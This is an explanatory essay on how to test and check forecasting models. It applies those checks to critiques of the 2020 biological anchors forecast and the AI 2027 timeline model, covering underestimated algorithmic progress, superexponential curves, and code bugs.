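Some errors show up when people experiment with the model itself. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary each input over its plausible range and record how much the answer changes. In the earlier example of a smaller economy catching up with a larger one, cutting the smaller economy's growth rate from 6 to 4 per cent delays the catch-up date by 48 years. If it grows at 6 per cent, raising its starting size from 45 to 55 per cent of the larger economy brings the date forward by only about 7 years. Someone with time to research only one of these inputs would therefore do better to choose the growth rate.

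Varying one input at a time can mislead, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. If the smaller economy grows by only 4 per cent, the same change in starting size moves the date by about 21 years instead of 7. Varying the inputs together is safer, and is usually done by drawing thousands of random combinations.

Modellers often publish exact figures without testing how uncertain they are. *When All Models Are Wrong*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticises the often-repeated claim that holding carbon dioxide and its equivalents at 450 parts per million would give a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. According to the article, even a standard sensitivity analysis would reveal huge uncertainty around that figure. But a sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as the input ranges people choose, and it doesn't test the model's form.

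Another experiment is to give the model an input so extreme that everybody knows roughly what the answer should be. The driver's formula passes if a trip of zero kilometres takes zero minutes. The cubic gives −2 two steps before the first measurement, which is impossible if the numbers are people or hours, and anyone using it for those would have to explain why it should work forwards but not backwards. A hydrologist writing for the European Geosciences Union reports that models of water systems often behave in ways that contradict what is known about the real system, sometimes because of plain bugs and sometimes because of subtler numerical problems. However, a failure at an extreme that never occurs in practice may be harmless, and a pass doesn't prove much. The doubling curve gives a sensible ¼ two steps back but still gives wrong answers for the cake.

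The code also needs checking against the written description, because the results may come from a different model than the one described. The best method is for a second person to rebuild the model from the description alone and compare the outputs, since rerunning the original code would repeat its mistakes. Any difference means there is a bug or the description leaves out a step. This check can catch slips such as the spreadsheet error in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, and titotal did something similar with the published code of AI 2027. Rebuilding a model can't catch a bad assumption that appears in both the code and the description.

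### Modelling the model's own error

Once people know that a model has a structural error, they can try to estimate the error along with everything else. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed doing this in 2001 by adding a discrepancy term:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the model's parameters, and δ(x) for the gap between the model and reality under those conditions. Nobody knows δ, so the method treats it as a smooth curve that is zero on average and estimates its shape from the data.

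O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrated the idea with an imaginary machine. In theory, its output is 0.65 times the effort put in. In practice, friction wastes some of the effort:

output = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the machine produces about 2.17 instead of 2.6. Suppose an engineer doesn't know about the friction and fits the model "output = βx" to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. More data will make the engineer more certain of a wrong value of β. With 11 measurements, the estimate is 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571, with a standard error of 0.012. With unlimited data, the engineer would be certain that β was 0.565.

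However, if the measurements come from efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate settles at 0.529 instead. A property of the machine should not depend on which measurements the engineer took, so refitting a model to different parts of the data is a simple test for structural error.

Adding the discrepancy term makes the range for β much wider and stops it from shrinking around a wrong value, although in O'Hagan's example the range still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, which is inside the range of the data, are accurate and improve as data accumulate. More data don't improve predictions at an effort of 6, because all the data come from efforts below 4.

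The data can determine only the sum of the model and its error. For any value of the model's parameters β, some error curve δ makes the total match reality exactly, so the measurements can't show how much of the total belongs to each. That split comes from the initial assumptions about δ, which can keep affecting the parameter estimates no matter how much data anyone collects, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026). The review still describes the method as a widely accepted gold standard for predictions within the range of the data. Newer methods all need assumptions too, according to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019).

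So somebody has to know something about the error already. An engineer who understands friction knows that the machine loses nothing at zero effort and more as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, needed realistic assumptions of this kind to recover the true β. To extrapolate, people must also know how the error behaves where they have no data. In the cake example, the doubling curve's discrepancy is zero at all four points, and nothing in the data indicates that it will be −848 at step 10. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the engineer's knowledge of friction.

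### A number for usefulness

Box's slogan says that some wrong models are useful but not how useful. Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, proposed an index for one common case, in which a linear model describes the average outcome for each of many people:

usefulness = variance of the noise / average squared bias of the model

The bias is the gap between the model's answer for a person and that person's true average. If the index is u, the best estimate for each person gives the model a weight of u / (1 + u) and the person's own data the rest. A wrong model is therefore more useful when the data are noisy, because relying on the data alone is then less accurate.

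Hector tried this on 33 people who wore Fitbit activity trackers, using a model that predicted their daily calorie burn from the distances they covered at three levels of effort. The model explained only about a third of the variation between people. Its index was 1.60, so each estimate gave 61.5 per cent of the weight to the model and 38.5 per cent to the person's own record. Hector also proved that, even when the model is wrong, combining it with the raw data at the ideal weights gives a lower expected squared error than using either alone.

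The ideal weights are hard to find because noise and bias both make the data differ from the model, and the investigator can see only their combined effect. To separate them, Hector has the investigator judge what share of the cases the model fits well. In one simulation, the model fitted only about a third of the cases well, but the calculation assumed half. The estimates had an average error of 43.4, compared with 30.0 when the model was ignored. Correcting the share to a third reduced the error to 27.4. The index therefore needs outside knowledge, as the discrepancy term does, and an investigator who overestimates how well the model fits can get worse estimates than with no model.

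The index is also of limited use for forecasting. A person's future outcome isn't available to mix with the model's prediction, so the forecaster has to use the model alone. The index then measures only how well the model has matched known cases.

### What nobody can test

Backtests and registered forecasts both need outcomes to check against, and some events have no precedent. Many AI timelines depend on how much progress will speed up once AI takes over AI research completely, and there is no past case of that to test them on. Thompson and Smith favour severe tests for forecasts that people make repeatedly, but question whether anyone can construct one for a long-range, one-off forecast.

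Thompson and Smith recommend testing how well such a model reproduces the past and which events it handles worst. They note that these tests may easily show that a model is inadequate but can do little to show that it is adequate. Their forecasting systems display a "purple light" when the model enters unexplored conditions or conditions for which there are no data, to signal that its output should not be interpreted in the usual way. A warning like this is worth building into any model, but it depends on the model's own variables, so it could miss a danger that affects none of them until too late.

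The other obstacle is that people can often test a model only as a whole. Suppose the driver believes that the airport is 72 kilometres away and that she averages 96 kilometres an hour. Both numbers are 20 per cent too high, but together they give the correct time of 45 minutes, so every trip will seem to confirm them. If she then looks at a map and corrects only the distance, to 60 kilometres, her forecast falls to 37.5 minutes, which is less accurate even though she has removed an error.

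A model's prediction depends on many assumptions at once, so a failed prediction doesn't identify the faulty one. Even a correct prediction can come from a model whose assumptions aren't all sound. This is a version of a problem that philosophers name after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Jebeile and Barberousse warn that modellers can adjust a model until it fits the data even when they know its hypotheses are doubtful. Parker lists the same problem among the main obstacles to evaluating models, along with scarce observations and models too opaque for people to follow.

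Errors are harder to find in large simulations. Builders divide these simulations into modules, such as one for clouds and one for oceans, which should let them test each part separately. But *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) argues that ordinary practice tends to break down the divisions. Builders replace processes they can't compute with simplified formulas, tune the numbers until the whole simulation works, and add improvised fixes. An error in the cloud module may then compensate for one in the ocean module. Builders can't always check a tuned number on its own, because it may not correspond to anything they can measure separately.

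## What went wrong in the 2020 biological anchors forecast of AI?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft forecast of when AI would transform the world, with a median date of around 2050. Nobody can check that date yet, but Cotra calculated it from inputs such as the falling price of computing, and people can now compare several of these inputs with data. The one she said she had studied least was far too low.

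The forecast was very influential. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, called it the most informative forecast he had found, with some caveats, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

### How the model worked

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that much. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the core of the report as a model with three factors:

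1. The training requirement, which is the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³.
2. Algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement every year.
3. The size of the largest training run, which grows as developers spend more and as each dollar buys more computation.

Nobody knew the training requirement, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts five of these "anchors", but one of them comes in different versions, and a full list has six entries:

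- the computation a human brain performs while growing up
- the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution, nearly all of them nematode worms
- a neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information
- a neural network that computes about as fast as a human brain, in three versions, depending on whether it has to learn tasks that last seconds, hours to days, or years

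Cotra gave each anchor a weight. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, these weights added up to 90 per cent, and the other 10 per cent covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

The last step was to find when developers could meet each possible requirement. Multiplying the second and third factors gives the growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If that growth is steady, then

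years to wait = log(computation needed / largest run today) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For example, a requirement a trillion times larger than GPT-3's is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. Each possible requirement leads to a date, and the weights turn those dates into probabilities. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a probability of about 15 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, puts the median at 2052. Rose Hadshar points out that these are dates by which the computation would be attainable. They therefore don't allow for delays in using it.

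Cotra was open about the weak points. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In the report itself she wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

### Where the 30 per cent came from

Her figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, a program that had set the standard in 2012. By 2019, new programs needed 44 times less. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, which is a gain in efficiency of about 70 per cent a year.

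Cotra then assumed a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on an image test, but nobody had a transformative AI on which to measure progress, and reducing the compute needed to train one might mean solving several separate problems. According to David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, she used halving times of 24 to 42 months, depending on the anchor. These are equivalent to efficiency gains of 22 to 41 per cent a year, though later accounts usually give a single figure of 30 per cent.

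The current estimate is about 200 per cent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Alexander's retrospective of February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the gap to the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and most of the easiest improvements had already been made, whereas work on the most advanced AI still had many left to find. Some improvements also help only large systems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the computation needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50, a gain that could not have shown up in a study of small image programs.

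Cotra had expected the image study to overstate the progress that mattered, and it understated it.

### How fast effective compute really grew

The most careful check of the inputs was done on Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model. Davidson's two main changes were to make progress depend on investment and research effort instead of assuming fixed growth rates, and to let AI take over part of the research before it could do everything, which speeds up the final stretch. This corrected a structural error in Cotra's model, the lack of such feedback, and by Alexander's account it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But the revised model still had slow growth in its starting inputs. The missing feedback also can't explain why AI ran ahead of the forecast in the early 2020s, because AI's help with research had barely begun to matter.

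John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, but Davidson's model had assumed about 2.5-fold. The settings Crox lists roughly reproduce the lower figure, since physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year in them and 1.9 × 1.3 is about 2.5.

Alexander, who relies on Crox, gives different numbers. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that the real figure was 10.7. The 10.7 is close to Crox's 12, but the 3.6 is probably a mistake, since the same post gives 3.6 as the *observed* growth of physical computation, before any gain from algorithms. It also fits the forecast badly, because crossing twelve orders of magnitude at that rate takes about 22 years, from 2020 to 2042. At 2.5-fold a year it takes 30 years, which matches Cotra's median, and at 10.7-fold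 it takes 12 years.

The table separates the two errors, using Davidson's settings and Alexander's observed rates.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.7-fold | 16 | 2036 |
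| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

These calculations are rough, because neither model keeps growth constant for decades. They may also overstate Cotra's error on physical computation. Alexander recalls in the comments on his post that she predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. If so, her own error was mostly about algorithms.

### Why the sensitivity analysis missed it

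A sensitivity analysis is supposed to catch this kind of problem. Cotra did an informal one, discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers a spreadsheet where they could change them. Even so, by Alexander's reckoning, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the middle of today's forecasts.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation instead of ranges that changed over time. Alexander thinks a formal analysis with such ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

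The effect of varying the rate of algorithmic progress would have depended on the range Cotra tried. With physical computation growing 1.9-fold a year, her slowest and fastest rates give waits of 33 and 28 years. That five-year difference looks minor beside the differences among the anchors, whose requirements varied by many orders of magnitude. Using the image study's rate without adjustment would have given a wait of about 24 years. To get close to the present estimates, Cotra would have needed a range that extended far beyond the study she relied on most.

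Schneider-Joseph points out that Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress on other tasks, mainly harder ones, with halving times from 25 days to 6 months. A 6-month halving time gives a wait of about 14 years. Cotra could reasonably have doubted that such fast progress would last, but including it in the range would have shown how much the forecast depended on this input.

Others also concentrated on inputs other than algorithmic progress. When the organisers of a forecasting tournament put its participants' estimates into Cotra's model, they noted that the price of computation and the growth of spending could shift the timeline significantly. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the problem. He argued that the elaborate model rested mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. Almost in passing, he added that the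 forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses.

### Does correcting one input rescue the model?

Alexander argues that the forecast would have looked prescient six years later if Cotra had got two growth rates right, and that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought it very close. He adds that she was right about much that her critics doubted, including the boom in data centres and the steady gains from larger training runs.

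The table gives this some support, since correcting the estimate for algorithms alone brings the date forward by 14 years. Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this omits a second change that Crox made. In Crox's calculation, faster growth moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. The cut rests on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The 2030 date was the average of three scenarios, two of which assumed that growth would slow.

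So the rescue needed a new guess about the hardest quantity in the model, and that guess had nothing to do with biology.

Schneider-Joseph found another problem with the requirement, and Alexander thought it interesting enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how efficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with the brain's, and she put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms improved a great deal in that time. Twenty years of progress amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30 per cent a year, but 9.5 at 200 per cent, so correcting the growth rate makes the efficiency estimate look much worse. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared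 AI with animals of different brain sizes, which might avoid some of the difficulty.

It is also hard to say what date a corrected model should have given. Alexander argues that 2030 is about right because it matches what people now expect, but they could be wrong, and their views are not independent of the model. One commenter on his post moved their forecast from about 2050 to about 2030 largely by putting different inputs into Cotra's framework, and said that the framework had influenced many others as well. That influence is a good reason to have published the model, but it also makes agreement between the corrected model and current opinion weak evidence for either.

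### Was the method tied to reality at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought the growth rates were irrelevant. In a 2021 essay he argued that the amount of computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is little help in estimating how much an engineered system needs. He also expected new methods to use computation differently, a change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent.

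Alexander's 2022 review quotes a good test from Yudkowsky's essay. The model implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the time before deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. If so, researchers using the old methods with 50 times the computing power should be able to match anything AI did in 2021. Yudkowsky clearly thought they could not. A 50-fold gain takes about 15 years at 30 per cent a year, while 200 per cent a year would produce a gain of about 14 million-fold over the same period. The test was a rough backtest of the input that failed, and anyone could have thought it through at the time. Alexander answered in 2022 that the model allowed for ordinary progress but not for changes of paradigm.

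By 2026 Alexander saw no change of that size. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had meant things like inference-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each answer, and training that rewards successful reasoning. Yudkowsky's essay had said that even a small shift within deep learning could upset the calculation if it reduced costs by more than half every two years. Alexander edited his post in response, though he had already argued that the effect was probably small compared with twelve orders of magnitude.

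Yudkowsky's essay argued that AI would come sooner than the model predicted, and the data since then favour that view. It is harder to credit him for the mechanism, because by his own account he withheld the details to avoid drawing attention to them, so there is nothing specific to score.

His case seems strongest on the anchors. Alexander defends them by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. He allows that this may have been luck. Suppose the driver doesn't know how far away the airport is, and one friend says 6 kilometres and another says 600. The geometric mean of their guesses is 60, which happens to be right. She would still be unwise to trust it, because neither friend seems to know anything about the airport. Averaging removes errors that scatter around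 the truth, and the nematodes give little reason to think that the anchors' errors did. The economist David Roodman had a related worry in April 2020, when he reviewed a draft and mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach.

Data could confirm or refute Cotra's forecast of growing training runs, and she did well on physical computation. Nothing comparable supports the step from an amount of computation to a transformative AI, and nobody can check that step until such an AI exists.

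### Had the answer been chosen in advance?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in the comments on Alexander's post that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion beforehand. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Ngo was suggesting the kind of motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deceit.

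Cotra's 2022 update brought her median forward to about 2040. She wrote that the changes came largely from thinking and talking to people, rather than from events. Ngo found it suspicious that the changes matched the shift in opinion around her, though he noted that they came before ChatGPT, which moved opinion most. Yudkowsky had made a broader version of this criticism in 2021, arguing that forecasts based on biology tend to put AI about 30 years after the date they are made. Cotra's original forecast fit that pattern, but Hans Moravec's 1990 forecast, which Alexander mentions, gave 2010, only 20 years ahead.

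Alexander had taken the idea seriously but came to believe it less. He argued that the image study was practically the only available measurement of algorithmic progress, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another number. Ngo answered that the 2022 update changed about five other things, each of which shortened the timeline, so she had plenty of room to reach a different answer. Cotra also had some freedom in the disputed input, since she roughly halved the study's yearly rate by judgement and set aside its faster results. But she gave her reasons and said that many readers would want to change the number.

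Many people in 2020 did not consider 2050 a respectable forecast for transformative AI because it sounded alarmingly early. Superforecasters in a forecasting tournament, who had strong records on shorter-range questions, supplied inputs for Cotra's model that gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When they were asked for the probability directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but as far as anyone can now measure, its faults had made its dates too late.

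Ngo admits that his suspicion is hard to disprove, and no later data on computation will settle it. Forecasters can reduce such suspicion by writing down each input, with a range and a reason, before calculating the date, and by publishing any changes they make afterwards.

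## How did the AI 2027 timeline model fare under criticism?

The AI 2027 timeline model was audited line by line within three months, whereas people waited years to compare Cotra's inputs with data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. One of the story's five research appendices contained the timeline model, a program of about 300 lines.

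AI 2027 took its year from one author's median forecast and a crude predecessor of the timeline model, not from the model itself. The authors then worked on the story and the model together for months.

### How the April 2025 model worked

The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It measured progress by METR's time horizons, using an 80 per cent success rate instead of the usual 50, which gives shorter horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI of early 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes.

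The simpler of the model's two methods went as follows:

1. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic, another author, chose 1.5 months.
2. Count the doublings needed to get there from 15 minutes.
3. Estimate how long those doublings will take. The authors put the first at 4.5 months. They gave a 45 per cent chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the last, and about the same to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. The remaining 10 per cent went to growth that slows down.
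4. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up AI research along the way, and add a few months for the new AI to become cheap and fast enough.

The program repeated this many times with inputs drawn at random from each author's ranges, which turned the guesses into a probability for each date. Step 4 applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" one eventually grew faster than an exponential.

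### Why the horizon became infinite

In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. The time for n doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α months, whatever the starting horizon.

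The table shows the effect, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out the speed-up in step 4.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |
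| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. With steady doubling, this puts their dates more than two years apart, but on the superexponential curve the gap is only about eight months. The curve mostly determines the date, whichever threshold is used. It reaches infinity around the start of 2029, and titotal pointed out that for 2030 the formula gives a negative number with an imaginary part. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the program's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

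The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how quickly AI improves depends on how capable it already is. Under that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 36 doublings behind the original starting point. Its first doubling would take about 16 years, and its horizon would take over 160 years to become infinite.

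This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it does not explain why the figure should be 10 per cent. With 5 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15 per cent, after 30 months. The April model used 10 per cent in every superexponential run, much as Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress. When the critique appeared, Lifland was already finishing an update that replaced the single value with a range.

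AI 2027's better arguments concern the shape of the growth curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. METR's researchers had made the same argument. Long tasks also depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

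Even if AI 2027 is right that growth must eventually speed up, the speed-up need not have begun in 2025. Lifland's own intuitions suggested a later start. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. His estimates implied that each doubling would be about 7 per cent quicker than the last between hours and weeks, and 30 per cent quicker between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons relative to long ones, but found no equally simple curve that did better.

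### What the audit found in the code

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, which its authors had not done. The model represented AI's help with research as a multiplier, set at 1.1 in 2025 and rising until the superhuman coder arrived. Run backwards, the multiplier fell below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. The model implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent.

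titotal blamed an unjustified equation. The authors traced the trouble to a bug. Their program filled in the values between the start and the finish by interpolating the whole multiplier, when Lifland had meant it to interpolate only the gain above 1. With his estimate of 8.5 for the finish, the multiplier halfway there was

- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting this one line of reasoning delayed the median by nine months, according to the AI Futures Project. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The group attributed the good fit largely to luck, and admitted that it would have found the bug if it had tried a backcast before publishing.

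The next problem was in the method the authors preferred, called "benchmarks and gaps". It began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on these tasks and used it to estimate when AI would reach the score they expected from the best human. This gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal discovered that the simulation never used that result. Instead, each author had entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the charge because one of its tables listed the ranges. Lifland said the curve had informed the ranges.

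The curve itself depended on a guess, because AI 2027 fixed its ceiling at 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit showed AI already close to its maximum. Lifland replied that it made no sense to trust a fit that levelled off at 0.5 when known solutions scored 1.0. He was right to overrule the fit, but it is hard to see what the data then contributed. The rest of the method consisted of another horizon extrapolation and direct estimates of a series of further gaps, which added up to about two years.

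The graph that most people saw did not come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier than the last, while the model used 10 per cent. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the story, shared versions of the graph with newly released AIs added and treated their fit to the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo warned that it was far too early to judge. After titotal pressed the point, Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the curve did not represent them.

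The AI 2027 team later found a second bug, which had made the line too high in 2025. They argued that this meant they had understated their case, since the new AIs would have looked even better against the model's real path. That seems true, but they learned it only after the critique made them check.

### Six curves and what has happened to them

Even without bugs, the model's forecast would have depended on the choice of curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and could see almost no difference in fit. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The full AI 2027 curve had at least nine adjustable numbers, and METR had only 11 data points.

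The table gives the dates at which titotal's six curves, mentioned earlier, reach the two thresholds.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual speeding up since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
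| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

The first two curves have now failed. In November 2026 METR estimated that the best public AIs had time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, and their 80 per cent horizons must be shorter. Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 working hours. Companies have stronger unreleased AIs, but probably not ten times stronger on this measure. The other four curves are still possible, although growth since 2025 has been much faster than METR's long-run trend.

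The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. They did not think it was a reason not to publish one of the curves.

### Concessions and new dates

Lifland replied the day the critique appeared. He awarded titotal the $500 bounty, promised to correct the write-up, and maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. He and his co-authors later paid another $500 to Peter Johnson, who had also found mistakes. With Lifland's inputs and all the corrections, including a few they found themselves, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The AI Futures Project estimated that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

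The authors wrote that such errors are normal in a young field. That may be true, but a reader who had planned around the first figure would have relied on a probability almost twice as high as the one they gave after they corrected their program.

Their forecasts have changed direction since then, and so has the milestone they forecast.

| Date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model: August 2027 or December 2028, depending on the method. Kokotajlo's own view: 2028. Lifland's: 2030 |
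| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model: 2029 or 2030, depending on the method |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: 2027 |

An automated coder is a slightly less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would choose its AIs over a team of the world's best human researchers.

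The December 2025 entry comes from a new program, the AI Futures Model. It dropped RE-Bench and started its simulations in 2012, so every run now included a backcast. It was also more complicated than the old model, although titotal had warned that extra parts often make a model worse when data are scarce. Its developers replied that they would have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition anyway, and that readers could see the adjustments more easily if they were in the model. Someone at METR preferred a simpler version and published one, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

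Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why their dates had moved earlier again by April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because METR had revised its tasks and new AIs had kept to the faster trend measured since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. This was a judgement he made because a new AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With steady growth and a doubling time of 4 months, the lower horizon brings the date forward by about six months.

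### A better anchor than task length

The AI Futures Project had called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a line quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises how much people rely on the measure. By August 2026 the project was less enthusiastic. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the time-horizon method as serviceable but with "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential growth was, which could make their forecasts differ enormously. titotal had made both points, at least in outline, 14 months earlier.

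Their new favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate, then

wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that an automated coder required an uplift of about 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

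The threshold now matters much less. The uplift needed was 32 in the full model, and using that figure adds less than four months. Measuring current uplift is the difficult part. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of more than 44 months, and an uplift of 4 gives about 13. The new method therefore has a weak input too, but researchers can improve this one with better studies, whereas no study in 2025 could show how long a horizon a superhuman coder needed.

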